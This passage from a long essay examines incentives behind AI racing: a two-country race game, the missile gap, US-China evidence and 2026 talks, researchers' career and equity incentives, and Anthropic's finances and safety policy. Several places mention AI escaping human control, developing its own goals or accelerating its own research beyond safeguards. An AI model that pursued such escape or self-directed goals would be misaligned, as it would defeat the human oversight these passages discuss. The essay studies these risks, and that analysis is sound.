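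The students also underestimated one another's concern about military use. Thirty per cent were concerned, but the students thought that only 17 per cent of people in their field were. Hugh Gusterson had noticed a similar misjudgement among the weapons designers at Livermore. A new employee who believes that nobody else objects is less likely to speak up, and that silence helps persuade the next new employee that nobody objects. An open letter with hundreds of names can correct that mistake even if the managers ignore it.

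### The case for military work, and a reply

People who favour military work mostly describe it as protection. In the CSET survey, about 65 per cent of those who gave a reason in their own words mentioned doing good, most often for their country. Chell argues that it would be naive to assume adversaries are not developing military AI as fast as they can, and irresponsible to hold back. This is the deterrence argument, that an enemy is less likely to attack a country that can defend itself. Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has written that a society that sends people into danger owes them the tools to do their job.

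Another argument is that elected governments should make military decisions. In a democracy, voters choose the government that controls the armed forces, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. If those managers can veto a lawful operation, a private company is making a decision that belongs to the public. OpenAI's published principles reflect this view. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the principles describe the company's role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

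Both arguments are serious, and a person could accept them and be right to take the job. They are strongest when the threat is real and the weapon works. But neither shows that every military use is defensive, and "lawful" is a weak limit where laws have not been updated for the technology. The argument from democracy also requires governments to obey the law. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but did not agree that it could punish a supplier for speaking out.

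Critics reply that appeals to national security lead builders to accept lower safety standards than they otherwise would. Some of the evidence comes from supporters of military AI such as Chell, who told Dennis that safeguards generally mean slower progress and fewer results. He said that enemies using AI now make decisions so quickly that American forces must use it to respond, with a person supervising from outside the system. He thought the country should go ahead despite what he called a real risk of an intelligence failure, though such a risk would normally be a reason to wait in civilian engineering.

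However, a safeguard that does little harm in a civilian chatbot can be dangerous in a weapon, because soldiers under fire may die if the system they rely on stops answering. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's concern about reliability, and it is reasonable. But it also supports Anthropic's caution, because a model that may refuse unexpectedly may also pick the wrong target unexpectedly. That is a reason to test such systems more thoroughly before using them in combat, whoever sets the terms.

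Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties were more worried about the effect on other companies. In October they urged the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get it blacklisted. A company with no restrictions would not face this risk, so the designation rewards those that never set any. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. If Congress wrote the limits into law, they would bind every supplier, and no company would lose a contract for insisting on them.

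## When is it true that a rival nation will build it anyway?

An American law limiting AI would not bind Chinese companies. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) often hears people who talk about AI safety argue that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many people around the AI industry had defended American strategy to him on these grounds just after admitting that they were not experts on China.

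According to this argument, building risky AI is necessary because a rival nation will build it anyway. Whether the argument works depends partly on facts about China and partly on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing, which the argument leaves out. A simple game with invented numbers shows how these two factors are related.

### A race between two countries

Two countries are trying to build a very powerful AI, and the prize for building it first is worth 100. If both are careful, nothing goes wrong and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. If only one races, there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and otherwise the racer wins 80 per cent of the time. If both race, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and otherwise each again has an even chance of winning. A disaster destroys the prize, and each country also loses an amount D.

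If the rival is careful, a country that races has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and then an 80 per cent chance of winning 100. It also has a 10 per cent chance of losing D, so its average result is 72 − 0.1D. Being careful would give it 50, so racing is better when D is below 220.

If the rival races, a country expects 18 − 0.1D from being careful and 40 − 0.2D from racing too, so racing is again better if D is below 220. Each country should therefore race if D is below 220 and hold back if D is above it, whatever the other does. When D is 100, the results for one country are as follows.

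| | The rival is careful | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 8 |
| It races | 62 | 20 |

Both countries race and get 20 each, although they could have had 50 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each government can truthfully say that its rival would race anyway and that its own country would be worse off if it stopped alone. An agreement would help both, but each would gain by breaking it, so neither should rely on a promise it can't check.

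If D is 300, the same claim about the rival is no longer a reason to race. A careful country facing a racing rival expects to lose 12, but it would expect to lose 20 if it raced too. People who say AI could kill everyone presumably think a disaster would be far more than 2.2 times as bad as winning would be good, so they need a further belief to defend racing.

One candidate is that losing would itself be terrible. If a rival's victory lowers the loser's payoff by 100, on top of the missed prize, the threshold for D rises from 220 to 540. Another candidate is that racing adds less to the danger than the game assumes. Nobody knows how much it adds, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) support the game's assumption that it adds some. They write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the less cautious a developer is, for example because of perceived competition, the more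 likely an accident becomes.

Whether the rival is competing at all also matters. A country with no competitor would get 100 by being careful and at most 90 by racing, so it should never race, however small D is.

The two countries may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks D is 300 and the other thinks it is 100, the worried country holds back and expects to lose 12, while its rival races and expects to gain 62. If the worried country could persuade its rival that the danger is real, both would hold back and it would get 50. A government that fears AI therefore has a selfish reason to share its evidence with a rival.

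### What more information does

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more general model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Any number of teams compete, and each has a fixed level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precautions wins. The risk depends only on the winner's precautions, with full precautions ruling out disaster and none making it certain. Teams may also differ in how much they mind losing, a factor called enmity. In this model, more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on skipping precautions than on ability.

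They also found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. In one case, two teams consider losing as bad as disaster, ability and precautions count equally in deciding who wins, and each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, each takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both abilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, because otherwise the other team could overtake it by taking fewer. A leader that is far ahead is fairly safe, but one in a close contest takes almost no precautions. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is about 67 per cent.

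This result covers teams that are certainly competing and learn how close the contest is. It doesn't cover a team that learns its rival isn't competing, and such a team would have no reason to hurry. So whether spying on a rival makes the world safer may depend on what the spies find.

The model also suggests that a long lead helps safety, and some advocates of racing agree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that authoritarian states could use it to conquer the world. He also wrote that a tight race would be the most dangerous, because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other.

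Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to this kind of argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accepted that superintelligence might give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argued that this would make a race self-defeating. A state about to lose for good would have a reason to attack first. The builders would have less time to learn how to control the system. If they did control it, whoever held that power could threaten the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

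Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will not do so alone. A small change turns the game into one. Keep D at 100, and suppose a country racing alone must expect an attack or sabotage that lowers its payoff by 20 on average. Racing against a careful rival is now worth 42 instead of 62, so holding back is better, but racing is still better if the rival races. Each country should now do whatever it expects the other to do, so reliable evidence about the rival becomes extremely valuable.

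A threatened state might not dare to attack a nuclear power, in which case the dilemma is the harder one again. But an advocate of racing can't easily argue that superintelligence would matter less than feared, because that weakens the reason for racing too. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that the winner could completely dominate the losers. A Lawfare article objects that AI competition has no finish line, and that racing ahead often speeds up others because they quickly copy what the leader discovers. If so, the game overstates what racing achieves. If a lone racer wins only 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, the threshold for D falls from 220 to 40.

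### The missile gap

The United States has raced before against a rival's lead that did not exist. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach another continent, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November, in the Gaither Report, a panel of experts warned President Eisenhower of a coming "missile gap". In secret estimates, the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. That many could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the country unable to strike back.

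In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, worked on the problem at RAND. As a schoolboy he had written an essay against nuclear weapons. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls working seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND and turning down a generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. When a former teacher accused him of selling out for a high salary, he said he would gladly do the work without pay.

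Rigley's phrase "convinced by necessity" explains Ellsberg's part in this better than money or vanity does, but he had been convinced of something false. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had unintentionally but inexcusably made the world less safe.

Haydn Belfield, who studies risks to humanity's survival, has compared Ellsberg with the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years because he feared what it could lead to. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to urge President Roosevelt to build a bomb before Germany did. Germany decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. Belfield thinks Szilard and Ellsberg both helped bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner, perhaps ten years sooner for the bomb and five for the missiles, to beat rivals that were not racing. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026)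 compares the 1939 letter with the position of AI builders today.

Those dates are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Belfield also accepts that the physicists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. The game supports this view, because if a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic, even a modest chance of one could justify a race. Finding out later that there was no German bomb doesn't make the original decision foolish. It is harder to defend failing to check whether a rival is building the weapon, or carrying on after learning that it isn't. The United States did not slow its missile programme after 1961 either.

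Secrecy made the mistaken belief in a missile gap harder to correct. Army and Navy analysts had doubted the gap, but the Air Force's view prevailed, and officials classified the 1961 estimate above top secret. Ellsberg thought his access to secrets had misled him, because the secret estimates were wrong and he felt privileged to read them.

Two cases can't show how often countries wrongly believe they are in a race. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. Soviet leaders had false alarms too. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders assumed the Americans were cheating, although President Nixon had closed the American programme.

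In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Belfield and a co-author asked officials to examine each new claim of a race on its merits. They borrowed the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up poorly matched to the danger a state really faces.

### Is China racing towards the same thing?

The comparison with Sputnik came up again in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that alarmed Washington. Within days Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

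Later that year Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close. China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and there was no sign of a giant state project to build it. The leaders wanted factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the race to AGI was between American companies, which used China to justify it.

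Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that China's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 does, but promises only to explore ways of developing it. The state has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a national project would probably require. The Chinese start-up Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

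American advocates of racing often make a different claim, so this evidence doesn't fully answer them. Aschenbrenner wrote that China had a clear path to becoming competitive once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", so he allowed that it might not have done so yet. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. That argument is about how bad losing would be, and it could be right even if nobody in Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates commonly also claim China would race whatever the United States did, and the missile gap is a reason to check that premise.

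The newest evidence has weakened Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's case. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Leaders of Chinese companies now talk openly about AI that improves itself, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). It is still plausible that the Chinese state has no Manhattan Project for AGI, but it is harder to maintain that nobody in China is racing towards it.

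Chinese institutions have also begun to take the danger more seriously. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's opinion, not a change of policy. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes more practical signs of concern. Tencent had just published an 81-page safety report that included outside tests, and DeepSeek had paid a third party to examine whether its model could escape human control. Such reports had been rare, however. Only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 had come with a safety report from the developer.

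For now, though, many Chinese engineers think the danger is remote. Some told Mint that they trail American companies by months or more and that an existential threat looks distant. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, pointed out that people at the American companies may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. In the game, this is the case where one side thinks D is 300 and the other thinks it is 100. This suggests that American companies should want Chinese engineers to know about the worst behaviour found in American models, as long as the description doesn't help them build such models.

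### How far ahead is far enough

A country could hold back if it were far enough ahead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has called for a slower pace, argued in 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer.

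Qian thinks the obstacle to a slowdown is fear of losing more than Chinese capability. Measures of general ability have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, so people who fear losing point to other things, such as China's supply of engineers or electricity. Qian responds that of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. She concludes that neither advantage would matter much during a slowdown of limited length.

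Other measures make the American lead look smaller. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A small difference in test scores may still take months to close, so the two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, but an official inclined to see a threat can focus on the test scores.

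In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that it was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. On Amodei's reasoning, a lead that large would leave room for a considerable slowdown. If a narrow lead and a wide one both count as reasons to keep going, China's behaviour does not decide whether the United States slows down.

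### Who gains from talk of a race

Fear of China has been useful to many American companies. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer. One of the officials later concluded it was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, the head of Scale AI, a company with a $249 million Pentagon deal, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling him that America must win the AI war.

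Others have cited competition with China to resist regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. In 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. The fund opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

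Aschenbrenner's essay called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Shortly after publishing it, he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy companies and data centres. By May 2026 the fund managed over $1.5 billion. He now loses money if people stop believing the essay's argument, though he may believe it himself and have invested for that reason.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million. This funding does not obviously favour the article's conclusion, since the article criticises both companies.

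A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. The companies also disagree about what competition with China requires. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each has recommended the policy that suits its business, which is a reason to look for evidence about China from people who sell neither models nor chips. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, sells neither but is hardly neutral. It quoted Chinese experts who dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a way to hold China back. Washington has similar suspicions about China. One of the experts predicted that no company would really slow down.

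An engineer with doubts can also use the story to justify continuing the work. Mills would have recognised "China will build it anyway" as a reason that colleagues, investors and members of Congress all accept, and it is easy to repeat. Once enough people repeat it, the belief can start to produce the race it describes, much as MacKenzie found with missile accuracy. At an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the White House's plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to argue their case.

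### The talks of 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed this from the Chinese side. Both leaders limited their ambitions. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

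The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a 10 November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on some joint guardrails but didn't describe them. Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that a human must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead and that the government was tightening China's access to chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve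 humans, Bessent says*.

Thorbecke called the military understanding the lowest imaginable bar. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less surprised. He told a panel that the September results might be nearly the most the US-China relationship would allow, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

These agreements don't limit how fast either country develops AI, so the temptation to race is unchanged, but they could change what each side believes. A rival that warns of a serious accident provides evidence of how large D is, which it would otherwise have reasons to hide. Shared testing methods could make it easier to recognise a careful developer, which both countries must be able to do before either can safely rely on a promise to slow down. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA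 that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree which were serious enough to share.

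## How does money make it costly to stop?

A researcher who refuses to build a dangerous AI system gives up pay and career prospects, while almost all the benefit goes to other people. Katja Grace, who has led surveys of AI researchers, examined the consequences of this in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). She was responding to the idea that almost nobody would want to deploy advanced AI if it really endangered humanity.

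### The sum for one person

Economists call a cost that someone's action imposes on other people an externality. Human extinction would be an extreme case, because the person who risked it would bear only a tiny part of the loss. Grace argued that somebody who strongly wants humanity to survive may still take the risk if they gain from the work, the danger is uncertain or far off, and they don't value humanity's survival vastly more than everything else they care about.

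One of her examples is a customer choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. The customer believes that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity and dislikes this, but will not pay an extra $9,900 to make so small a difference. In another example, someone must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. They think there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one, but calling off the project would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future a lot, but not ten times as much as their career.

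Suppose a technologist values humanity's future at ten times their own career, and stopping would end that career. If going ahead carries a 1% risk of destroying humanity's future, the expected loss is a tenth of a career, so they go ahead. Stopping would be the better choice only if they valued humanity's future at more than 100 careers.

Grace added that going ahead adds even less risk if others would do the same anyway. If the builder thinks it 90 per cent likely that the project would proceed without them, refusing lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, and the break-even value rises to 1,000 careers. If p is the chance of catastrophe and q is the chance that the project would continue regardless, the break-even value is 1 ÷ (p × (1 − q)) careers.

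This assumes that a replacement would be just as careful. If the builder thinks a replacement would run a 1.2 per cent risk, and there is a 90 per cent chance of being replaced, leaving carries an overall risk of 1.08 per cent, which is worse than the 1 per cent risk of staying. A builder who believes they are slightly more careful than their replacement can therefore have no reason to leave, however much they care about humanity.

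If a career is worth $8 million to the person who has it, and giving it up brings a 0.1 per cent chance of saving all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, then quitting saves 8 million lives on average, at a dollar each. Most people would pay a dollar to save a stranger's life, but the same people might well keep the job. Grace observed that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. Builders who go ahead may be no more selfish than other people and just have more dangerous work.

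The sum leaves out several things that people care about. Somebody with a sense of duty may think it wrong to expose others to a 1 per cent risk of death without asking them, whatever the benefit. Reputation can count for or against stopping, since a builder may fear being remembered for a disaster or being known as the colleague who gave up. Few engineers would lose a whole career by refusing, either. If the next best job is nine tenths as good, they lose a tenth of a career, and the 100 falls to 10.

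The builder's own survival matters more now than when Grace wrote. She expected the harm in many cases to come decades after the decisions that led to it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic now puts the chance that AI kills humans within the next decade above 10 per cent (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Take a builder who cares only about their own family and values its survival at 20 careers. For them, a 1 per cent risk is as bad as losing a fifth of a career, which is not enough to make them stop, but a 10 per cent risk is as bad as losing two careers, which is enough. But if the project would probably continue without them, stopping does little to protect the family, so even a selfish builder who fears AI has a reason to stay and be paid.

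Grace showed that caring people could act this way, but she did not measure how many builders do. Few people consciously weigh their careers against the future of humanity. She concluded only that knowing about the danger seems unlikely to reliably remove the economic incentive.

### What an employee would give up

Researchers and companies that had called for caution in 2023 were racing to build AI less than two years later. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, explains this more bluntly by saying "it's all about incentives". Its article repeats the remark about the nice house and car that Michael Nielsen heard at a party. It also reports the journalist Andrew Marantz's view that the speaker might be greedy or in denial, but might also be ambitious, because nobody gets into the history books by prudently not building something. Nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff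 had left, according to the article, so the incentives evidently did not keep everyone there. Some of those who left could find similar work at a rival, so they would have given up much less money by leaving.

Shares usually tie people to a company more closely than salaries do. An employee typically receives them in instalments over several years and loses the rest by leaving early. Their value also depends on what investors expect, so an employee can lose money when the company just grows more slowly. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic's shareholders were talking about a $2 trillion valuation. Growth then slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, and expectations fell to about $1.3 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Shares worth $3 million at the first valuation would be worth just under $2 million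 at the second, even though Anthropic had not stopped anything and its sales were still rising fast.

Employees can want a high share price for unselfish reasons. Many Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity. The company also matches employees' donations, which added $2 billion to its costs in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the company slows down and the share price falls, the pledged shares are worth less to the charities, so an unselfish employee has much the same financial reason to keep going as a selfish one.

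At OpenAI, shares could also keep people quiet after they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

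Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that included provisions for taking back shares. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and that they could keep their shares.

Nobody knows how many people the agreements silenced, because someone who had signed one could not say so. The agreements would also have affected people still working at OpenAI. Like Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos, an employee with doubts could have watched worried colleagues leave without hearing why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from raising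 safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

Six months before those agreements became public, OpenAI's employees had shown how much power they held. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to both men and to any staff who followed them. By Monday evening more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within the week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

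OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

Several things besides money could well explain why the employees signed the letter. The directors had hardly explained their decision and did not tell the staff that the dismissal was about safety, so signing was not a vote against safety. In the letter, employees accused the board of incompetence and complained that directors had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Many employees liked Altman. As more people signed, anyone who held out also became more conspicuous.

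Nearly everyone signed the letter, including people who had joined too recently to have many shares to sell. Ilya Sutskever also signed, three days after voting for the dismissal. Microsoft had said it would match employees' pay, so they risked little pay by threatening to leave. Comparing employees who had a lot to sell with similar colleagues who had nothing to sell might show how much the share sale mattered, but too few people refused to sign to make that comparison.

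The revolt is better evidence about the limits of a board's power. OpenAI's founders had given control to a nonprofit board with no duty to make money for investors, so that it could put the mission first. But the directors could not run the company without its staff, and a much richer company was ready to hire every employee. Even a board that did not care about profit would have had to consider what its employees stood to lose.

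### What a company owes

A company's managers have to pay its bills as well as protect the value of its shares. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and some payments extend to 2045. Hürriyet Daily News counted at least $417 billion that Anthropic must pay regardless of how its business is doing.

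Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo attributes the loss mainly to the donation programme and to $5 billion spent on computers rented at short notice, which cost much more than computers booked years ahead. Four such quarters would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in the following year, and Anthropic also has about 5,300 people to pay. It has planned its spending on the assumption that it will keep growing.

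But Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, most of what it had ever raised, the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Before its November share sale, the company estimated that the sale and a private placement would bring in another $84.6 billion after fees, Observer reports. Together these sums would cover well over two years of commitments at the coming year's rate, even if customers paid nothing. Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for several months, but a pause long enough for customers to move elsewhere would be harder to afford, because the bills would continue without their revenue.

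Customers seem to want the newest models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. A six-month pause would cost less than that figure suggests, because many of those customers had switched from an older Claude model and would have kept using it if nothing better had appeared. That depends partly on rivals. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, and none of the leading paid models has remained the best for long. Prices are also falling quickly, so a company that stopped improving its models would soon have to sell them for much less. The research firm Morningstar estimates that processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and costs 50 cents now.

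Some of Anthropic's investors also profit directly when it trains larger models. Google and Amazon own shares in the company, rent computers to it and resell its models. Google, Microsoft and the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom were among the business partners due to buy $26 billion of shares privately alongside the public sale. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion with Google's cloud business alone. If Anthropic trained fewer models, Google might lose money both as a shareholder and as a supplier.

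### What Anthropic told its investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a Form S-1, a registration statement that describes its business and its risks. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability might outpace safety.

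Lawyers put as many risks as they can into these documents, because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue over it. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Its statements about competition are more informative, since investors can also sue over false statements. Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News. It listed among the risks its recent decision to delay training a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft.

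Wang and Soni found similar passages in a September draft. Anthropic wrote that new models drive its revenue and that constant, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It also said that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, and that the return on its safety spending was uncertain. Earlier that month it had disclosed that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week. But it told investors that it expected the market to reward safe and reliable systems. If it is right, caution will sometimes be profitable, because many business customers will not buy a system they can't trust, though they can notice an unreliable answer much sooner than a small chance of catastrophe.

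Thezvi also reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Most of Field and colleagues' interviewees counted that use of AI among the gravest risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that such research might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

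In the first of the amendments, on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, roughly by doing enough of the research to double its speed. In the second, eight days later, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that this does not contradict Anthropic's statement the day before that its newest model had not met the threshold, because that statement concerned a single model and the amendment concerned the company's whole research programme. Anthropic went ahead with the share sale nine days after the second amendment.

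Ordinary shareholders will not be able to force Anthropic to hurry by outvoting its managers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its seven founders will together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But investors can sell their shares, which lowers the value of employees' equity and makes it harder to raise money later.

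Investors do not always sell when a company slows down. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and the share price rose about 7 per cent that day. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Still, investors clearly did not panic. They may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, or expected better security to help the business.

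### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The fear of being overtaken has also changed what companies promise. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it committed to pause if its models became more dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. However, Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its requirements if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the danger. It said that it would admit the overall level of risk and press the American government to act.

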